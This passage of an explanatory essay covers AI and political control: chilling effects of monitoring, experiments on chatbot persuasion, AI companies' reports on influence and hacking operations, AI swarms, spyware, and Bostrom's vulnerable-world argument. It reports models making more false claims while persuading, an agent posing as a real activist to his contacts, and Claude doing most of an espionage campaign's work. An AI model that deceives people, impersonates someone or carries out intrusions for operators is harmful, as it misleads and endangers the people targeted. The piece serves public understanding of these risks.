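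A researcher writing for Tech Policy Press describes more direct evidence from social media. Participants changed their behaviour when they became aware of monitoring, and some posted less often, showed less emotion or chose more "appropriate" language. The researcher expects similar effects when people know that an AI company may be watching. That may be right, but someone alone with a chatbot has no audience to impress and may forget about the company. A better test would be to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that the police could read their conversations, then compare what the two groups asked over several months.

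A chatbot could also draw information out of people who were trying to keep it private. Staab and colleagues simulated this by instructing one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly working out the user's location, age and sex. Another copy played users who had been told not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the first copy guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. Real people might reveal less than the simulated users because they are more suspicious, or more because they are lonely and glad to talk.

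### From being identifiable to keeping quiet

Deanonymisation could make self-censorship more reasonable. A teacher who criticises her government under a false name might delete her account after reading that software can identify people like her for a few dollars, even if the software would have failed to identify her. Lermen and colleagues list this kind of self-censorship among the possible harms, but their experiments measured only whether software could identify people, not how people would react to learning that it could.

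Her caution would also make her harder to identify. In the film forums, people who had mentioned one film in both places were far less likely to be identified than those who had mentioned ten. So fear may reduce the data that surveillance needs, as Yang argues, but it does this by stopping the conversations in which people would discover that others agree. A ruler might accept having less data in return for keeping people from finding this out, at least until he needed to know what they thought.

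The people who stop reading are probably the merely curious rather than a government's most determined opponents. An organiser will look up a banned group because she needs the information, while a curious person can easily do without it. But in Lohmann's account of Leipzig, people who had never protested before mattered most, and a curious person who never finds out what the protest is about is unlikely to join it.

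Americans in 2013 also faced little risk of punishment for reading an encyclopedia. The effects could be much larger where police arrest people for what they read, or smaller where people have lived with surveillance all their lives and know how to get around it. A drop in reading about terrorism also doesn't mean that opposition to the government has fallen. In March 2015, about six months after Penney's data end, the foundation that runs Wikipedia and eight other organisations sued the NSA over its surveillance, arguing in open court that it was driving their readers away.

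## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

Fear of being watched can stop people saying what they think, but a ruler or party may also want to change their views. Davidson and colleagues' self-coup scenario and Amodei's warning about personal AI agents both assume that AI would be good at persuasion. Researchers can test part of that assumption by asking people for their views, having a chatbot argue with them, and asking again.

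### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which UK adults took part about 77,000 times. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the statement for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, including immigration, tax and healthcare. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

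On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people had talked to another model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The researchers also estimated how much each of several changes added:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
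| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply for its predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply for its predicted effect, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

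The system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A group that can't afford to build a leading model could therefore still run a persuasive one.

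The last row of the table matters most for surveillance because it shows how much personalization helped. The researchers gave some models the person's opening rating and their reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. None of these methods added more than a point. If watching people made propaganda much more effective, these models should have done far better than models without personal information. Years of private messages might help more than a few facts, but the researchers didn't test that. Surveillance data could also help a campaign decide whom to approach, such as undecided voters in a marginal seat, even if it does little to improve the campaign's messages.

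### More claims, and more false ones

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. But models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. At exactly 25 and 10 claims, a participant would see about 15 true claims and 10 false ones instead of eight true and two false.

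The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to keep producing facts, since a model may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by about 26 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. A campaign that cared only about winning could therefore spread a lot of false information without deciding to lie. This is one way public understanding could erode without anyone planning it, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

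### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several groups of skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026. A website randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which, to discuss one of ten British policies by text. The human persuaders included debaters, who had chosen the policies they thought they could argue best, and random members of the public. Every human group except the members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

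| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
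| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mainly from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Limits on the length and speed of replies might remove this advantage, but only if operators obeyed them.

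People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. That left them worse off than the citizens in Edmond's model, who know that the regime exaggerates.

The team then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, talking to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither the earlier conversations with canvassers nor those with AI had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

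Most of the change in opinion also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The contests also favored AI, because everyone communicated by text and the persuaders were strangers. A doorstep canvasser or a trusted friend might do better.

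### Chatbots and real candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a housing policy. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' views of candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

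Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about both candidates. About a third of the American shift remained weeks later, PsyPost reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A shift on this scale need not change a person's vote, since a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

Changing opinions and getting people to act may require different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate 2026 experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which AI got people to sign petitions and donate money. Its effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and the fact-heavy style that changed opinions worked less well for actions. A party that needs its supporters to turn out, or a ruler who needs people to stay at home, therefore can't assume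 that the style that best changes opinions will also get people to act as they want.

These experiments measure what people think of policies, candidates and charities in countries where it is safe to say so. None of them tests the kind of propaganda in Edmond's model, which works by convincing people that an uprising would fail.

### From a survey to an election

The researchers paid their participants to read and reply. A campaign has to find people willing to do this for nothing. A simple formula shows why that matters:

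change in the average = share of voters reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot shifts the people it talks to by 10 points but reaches only 2 per cent of voters. The average shift across all voters is then 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points, immediately afterwards. If a third of the effect lasts until polling day, the average falls to about 0.07 points. If a rival party has also used a similar chatbot on 1.5 per cent of voters, that cancels three quarters of the remaining shift.

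Even under generous assumptions, the campaign would have a modest effect on the vote. In an electorate of ten million, it would reach 200,000 people. If the 10-point shift meant that one in ten of them switched candidates and did not switch back, 20,000 votes would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which could decide only a very close election.

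*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 using traditional methods. The paper still concludes that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

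That could change as people grow used to discussing politics with AI, and covert operators reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Labeling AI-written messages may not protect people, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labels did not make such messages less persuasive.

Competing messages are a stronger protection. Participants in an experiment often hear about the subject only from the chatbot, while in a free election each side can answer the other. A government that blocks opposition chatbots removes their competing messages, so the same technology could help an autocrat more than a candidate in a contested election.

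### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same method can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then used evidence to argue against it over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants also became less convinced of conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

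Many people still believe the theory after a fall of this size. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that the government was hiding aliens would typically end up 64 per cent sure.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The correction lowers the number of believers in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044, and the data still show a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced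 the result in two experiments of their own.

Later experiments suggest that the evidence itself accounts for most of the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, it also persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human. Other researchers have tried the approach on harder cases. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, when there were fewer established facts to use. A 1,224-person study from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, applied it to conspiracy theories about Jews.

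AI can therefore help people govern themselves, for example by answering a voter's questions about a rumour that nobody else has time to check. But it can also persuade people of falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others whose title states its result, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Whether chatbots leave a population better or worse informed depends partly on their instructions, and therefore on who writes them.

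### Who controls the assistants

A popular assistant could shift average opinion more than a campaign chatbot because it already has a large audience. Suppose 60 per cent of adults use the same assistant and a slight bias in its answers moves each of them by 1 point. The average across all adults then moves by 0.6 points, three times as much as in the campaign chatbot example, although the effect on each person is a tenth as large.

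The assistant can also renew its influence with each conversation. If 40 per cent of an effect survives each month, and users have one biased conversation a month, the effect would build up to about 1.7 points after each conversation and then stop growing. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. They also point out that equal access to AI would not solve the problem, because a company that supplies both sides of an argument can decide which positions its models will defend. The company could also influence people without making false claims, for example if its assistant never mentions a planned protest.

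The risk of catastrophe probably depends more on the number of independent assistants than on how persuasive any one conversation is. If people use several assistants from companies that don't answer to the same government, one assistant's answers can reveal another's bias. A ruler who controls them all could make small changes to millions of answers, and few users would have anything to compare them with.

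None of the experiments described here tests this directly, because they compare individual conversations and never put one operator in charge of what a whole population hears. The nearest evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite is two studies of political conversations with chatbots, which they cite to support the claim that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views. These are *Hidden persuaders* (2024), by Potter and others, and a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that nobody had told to persuade. A better test, which an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow, would give everyone in some towns the same biased assistant for a year and people in other towns a mixture. It would then check whether both groups could still find out about a bad decision by their council and organise against it.

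## Recorded information and cyber operations

Since 2024, AI companies have published reports on the influence campaigns they catch, and governments, journalists and academics have investigated others. These records give some idea of how often real campaigns reach an audience.

### How an operation works

An information operation needs personas, content, distribution and feedback. The personas are the people or organisations that seem to be speaking, such as a retired teacher or a small-town newspaper. The content is what they publish. Distribution gets the content to readers through followers, adverts or an editor who accepts an article. Operators use feedback to learn which messages worked and to report to their bosses or clients.

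AI has made personas and content much cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in northern Bangladesh who used its model Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. AI can also do administrative work for influence operations. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator had Claude score articles by a radio station's staff, recommend whom to dismiss and write contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini models. They mainly used Gemini to speed up familiar work such as research, writing and translation.

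Distributing content is harder to automate than writing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, that used AI to generate seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

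The best evidence of what AI adds to a working propaganda site comes from DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. It began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found that its daily output then more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. People who read articles from before and after the change found the newer ones about as persuasive as the older ones. These findings don't show that more people read the site or changed their minds because of it.

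### How far the campaigns spread

Many investigators rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale. Category 1 campaigns stay within one community on one platform, Category 4 campaigns are carried by mainstream media, and Category 6 campaigns lead to a change in policy or a call for violence. Most of the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic rated in 2026 were Category 3 or lower.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that criticised American data centres and tariffs but drew almost no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came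 from elsewhere on the internet.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the campaign with the widest reach. Russian operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response. The operators also ran a fake research centre. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for.

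| Campaign | Scale | Target | Evidence of reach | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on data centres and tariffs | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | Mainly Americans | Category 1 | OpenAI: probably China |
| Fake local newspapers | About 70 websites, over 320 X accounts, 8,913 articles | US, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo | Category 2; little engagement | Anthropic: a French advertising agency with unknown clients |
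| Election platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Malaysian voters | Category 2; its own dashboard claimed millions of views | Anthropic: a technology company in Istanbul |
| International Burke Institute | A website, social media accounts and about a dozen Telegram channels | US and Europe | Low Category 3; Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | OpenAI: operators in Russia |
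| Radio station | Daily broadcasts | Central African Republic | Category 4 | Anthropic, after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner: the Russian state |
| Invented journalists | Seven false names, almost 100 articles | Readers in several countries | About a dozen real outlets published them | OpenAI: an unidentified operator, apparently for hire, from Iran |
| Fake research centre and other deceptions | Unwitting local employees | Latin America | Category 5; politicians in several countries commented | OpenAI: unidentified operators from Russia |

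The last three campaigns did best because they reached people through a radio station, a newspaper or a school that already had an audience. The Russians in Latin America used AI mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also asked ChatGPT to find events that they could falsely claim to have caused, so their accounts of their success aren't reliable.

AI may still make a rare success more likely by allowing more attempts. If each campaign had a 1 per cent chance of drawing in politicians, ten campaigns would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the campaigns are independent, but editors and platforms may learn from the first few, and 300 campaigns would compete for the same readers.

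### Silencing critics abroad

A campaign with only one target can achieve its purpose even if almost nobody sees it. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was editing progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and more than 100 tactics. One unit had published over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments.

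But many of the tactics were meant to wear down individual critics, which doesn't require a large audience. The user described spreading a fake obituary of one dissident, filing thousands of false complaints about another's posts, and having operators pose as American immigration officials to threaten a third. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or stopped entirely. OpenAI could match several of the tactics to material online but couldn't confirm all the claims, and three of the main targets still had active accounts.

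These methods extend the chilling effect to people the state's police can't easily arrest. They also require much less persuasive skill than changing an election result, so low engagement is poor evidence that they have failed.

### GoLaxy and the Pravda network

In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University published findings from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and generates messages to suit each profile. They include data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, and suggest that the company worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or profiling people psychologically.

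The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell, but weaker evidence of what it did. They don't show that the company had run a campaign in the United States, or how people elsewhere responded. Companies in this business have reasons to exaggerate. The operators of the Malaysian platform advertised it as "military-grade", although Anthropic found no sign that it had reached real communities.

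Investigators of the Pravda network have the opposite problem, because they can see an enormous amount of output but few readers. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in 2024 and traced it to a company in Crimea. Its websites republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the main English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

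The network may be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. If a chatbot searches the web for an obscure claim and finds 200 copies of the same article, it may repeat the claim to someone who would never have visited the site. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. A later study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with different questions and found disinformation in only 5 per cent of their answers. It also found that chatbots mostly cited the network where reliable sources had written little. If so, propaganda would be more successful on a neglected local story than on a widely covered war.

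### Swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues in *Science* in January 2026, forecasts a more capable kind of campaign, run by a swarm of many AI-controlled accounts. The accounts would keep their own identities and memories, word their messages differently while pursuing a shared goal, adapt to people's replies, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

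The main danger they describe is a false consensus. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to join a strike and reads a local forum where 40 accounts oppose it. If one program controls 30 of them, she may wrongly conclude that she is in the minority and stay at work. The program would only have to change her estimate of how many others would join, not her opinion of the strike. In Granovetter's and Kuran's models, that could be enough to stop a protest.

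Parts of this forecast already exist. The technology site Candid.Technology describes a commercial operation, exposed by Anthropic in 2025, that served at least four campaigns. It kept track of each persona's history and had its accounts answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. In 2026, Anthropic found an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, whose members shared an AI agent with long-term memory. The agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session. It also learned a real activist's style from about 8,400 of his posts and chatted with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

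But a human committee still approved that group's work, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had spread beyond the group's own media and supporting accounts. None of these operations both had all the features of a swarm and persuaded a large audience. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because investigators often catch networks by spotting identical posts, which a swarm would avoid.

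### Elections

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the "first AI election". The effects researchers found that year were much smaller than many had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta said that AI material made up less than 1 per cent of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been easy to make without AI.

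The most serious case of 2024 was in Romania, where the constitutional court cancelled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round. Declassified intelligence described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. Voters lost the election result even though it is unclear what part AI played in the campaign or how many votes the campaign changed. A ruler about to lose could dishonestly cite interference to cancel an election, even if that interference had little effect.

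Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to help spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu. Anthropic traced one Claude-written post to a Telegram channel, where it had about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority in the election.

Spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million for the American midterms of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed inside a Trojan horse, and he won. Strategists thought many of the adverts were too absurd to work, though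 one Republican expected AI adverts to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones by 2028.

The result can't show that the adverts had no effect, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them. A campaign that moved the margin by 0.4 points, as in the earlier chatbot example, could decide a close race but would go unnoticed in a landslide. Most of the adverts were also run openly by known candidates, so opponents could answer them.

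Covert foreign campaigns seem to have done little. CNA reports that intelligence agencies found only minimal efforts by Russia, Iran and others, and that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from one another. But *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies before the vote. Less effective monitoring may therefore explain some of the apparently low level of activity.

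### Spyware and stolen data

*Spyware* secretly copies messages, locations and recordings from someone's phone. In 2019, Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's election campaign when his phone was hacked with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. State television then broadcast doctored versions of his stolen text messages. The governing party won that election but lost power at the next one, in 2023, so the hacking didn't stop voters from eventually removing it. In January 2025, WhatsApp said that spyware from another company, Paragon, had targeted about 90 people, including journalists.

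Neither case depended on AI. AI is more useful for sorting through what spyware collects or for breaking into many systems at once. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), the targets included government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that there were about 30 targets and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Some of the passwords Claude claimed to have found didn't work, so its operators had to check its results.

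The campaign was ordinary espionage rather than an attack on dissidents, but the same methods could be used for political control. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a lone hacktivist who attacked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined data from these and earlier thefts in a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a particular political movement by name. A government could use such a search engine to find opponents without spying on them itself.

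Private data can also help an operator deceive people individually. Anthropic found an operator aligned with the Chinese government who collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. The operator was looking for people who might inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude helped identify those who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak. The operator also noted which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang, within reach of the Chinese police.

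Personal information did little to make chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. Stolen messages may be much more useful for recruiting informants or blackmailing officials than for persuading the public, because the operator could offer money to a man in debt or threaten his sister.

AI can also replace the engineers who build surveillance systems. Anthropic found that a single consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, had used Claude to design a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform ran on local AI models, so it could continue without Claude.

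### What the reports leave out

AI companies mostly see operations that use their own products, and often see them before they have published anything. Suppose 100 operations use a company's model, and 20 of them would reach a large audience if left alone. If the company shuts down 90 at random before they start, about two of the remaining ten will reach a large audience. The company will then report that 98 of the 100 reached almost nobody, although 20 would have reached a large audience without the shutdowns.

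Careful operators may never appear in the reports. The Chinese teams that OpenAI described said they had experimented with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which they could run on their own computers. OpenAI noticed their ChatGPT user partly because the user asked for help with paperwork. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so readers can't tell from them how common each kind of misuse is.

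The companies have commercial interests in what they publish. A report on a banned operation shows that a company is watching for abuse, but also that its model was useful to the abuser. OpenAI's report on the data-centre posts is about criticism of an industry in which OpenAI is a leading company, and some of the accounts had attacked OpenAI directly. Its findings may still be right, but investigators who don't sell AI should check them. Such checks are sometimes possible. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian influence in Africa, independently identified people behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

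The hardest thing to measure is whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this for Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election. They combined surveys of the same people before and after the election with records of which posts could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. That campaign came before modern language models, and the study covered only one platform. Repeating the study for an AI campaign would be difficult because X and Meta have since restricted much of the data access researchers once had.

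## Cases of restraint, and the argument for more surveillance

Legislatures can ban surveillance systems, agencies can decide not to build them, and companies can refuse to supply them. This restraint makes sense only if the surveillance would do more harm than good. Nick Bostrom gives the strongest reason to doubt that surveillance always does in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### If anyone could destroy a city

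Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear bombs were easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He can't keep the secret for long, because other physicists will soon work it out, and no government can confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks this difficulty was luck, and that a future discovery, perhaps in biology, might make mass destruction easy.

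Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

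Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. In a world of 8.2 billion, one in a million is 8,200 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent, the world would lose 82 cities. To keep the loss to about one city, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of them before they acted.

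Bostrom sketches a system that might manage this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the pictures and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuses. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's population that would be about $1.15 trillion. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the system at that price now.

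Accuracy could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that ratio would allow 820,000 innocent prisoners, or one in every 10,000 innocent people. At the 1 per cent error rate used in the earlier example of organisers, the system would flag 82 million innocent people. Officers could clear most of them by checking the recordings, but they could release no more than one plotter in 10,000 in the process.

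The system would also do little about dangerous governments. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, whichever state strikes first wins, so every state has a reason to attack. He thinks stronger control at home could make this worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. For such dangers he turns to global governance strong enough to force states to cooperate.

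### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom analyses these measures without simply recommending them. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument provides one reason for more surveillance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs other considerations. He warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

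Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear before building a monitoring system, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it fully on. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might still be safer than a reckless one begun in a crisis. Governments do legislate quickly when they are frightened. The US Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But the next government would inherit even a carefully built system, and could switch it fully on.

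Caplan had already warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyranny. Weighing one danger against the other requires estimating both. Suppose that universal monitoring cut the chance of devastation this century from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but raised the chance of a permanent world dictatorship from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, monitoring would be a mistake, though it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of dictatorship only to 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good enough evidence to estimate the real ones.

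In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes produces bad policy. His first point weakens the claim that the world already needs such a system, but it would offer little reassurance if the danger came from a single discovery, as in Szilard's case, because no trend would precede it.

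### Narrower defences

Governments can often guard a dangerous material more easily than they can watch everyone who might misuse it. Nuclear inspectors, for example, concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order and customers unable to buy their own synthesis machines. With 50 such companies, inspectors would need to visit 50 places rather than watch 8.2 billion people. He also favours background checks in some laboratories, better outbreak monitoring and improved air filters. Vaccines and filters have the further advantage of protecting people whoever the attacker is.

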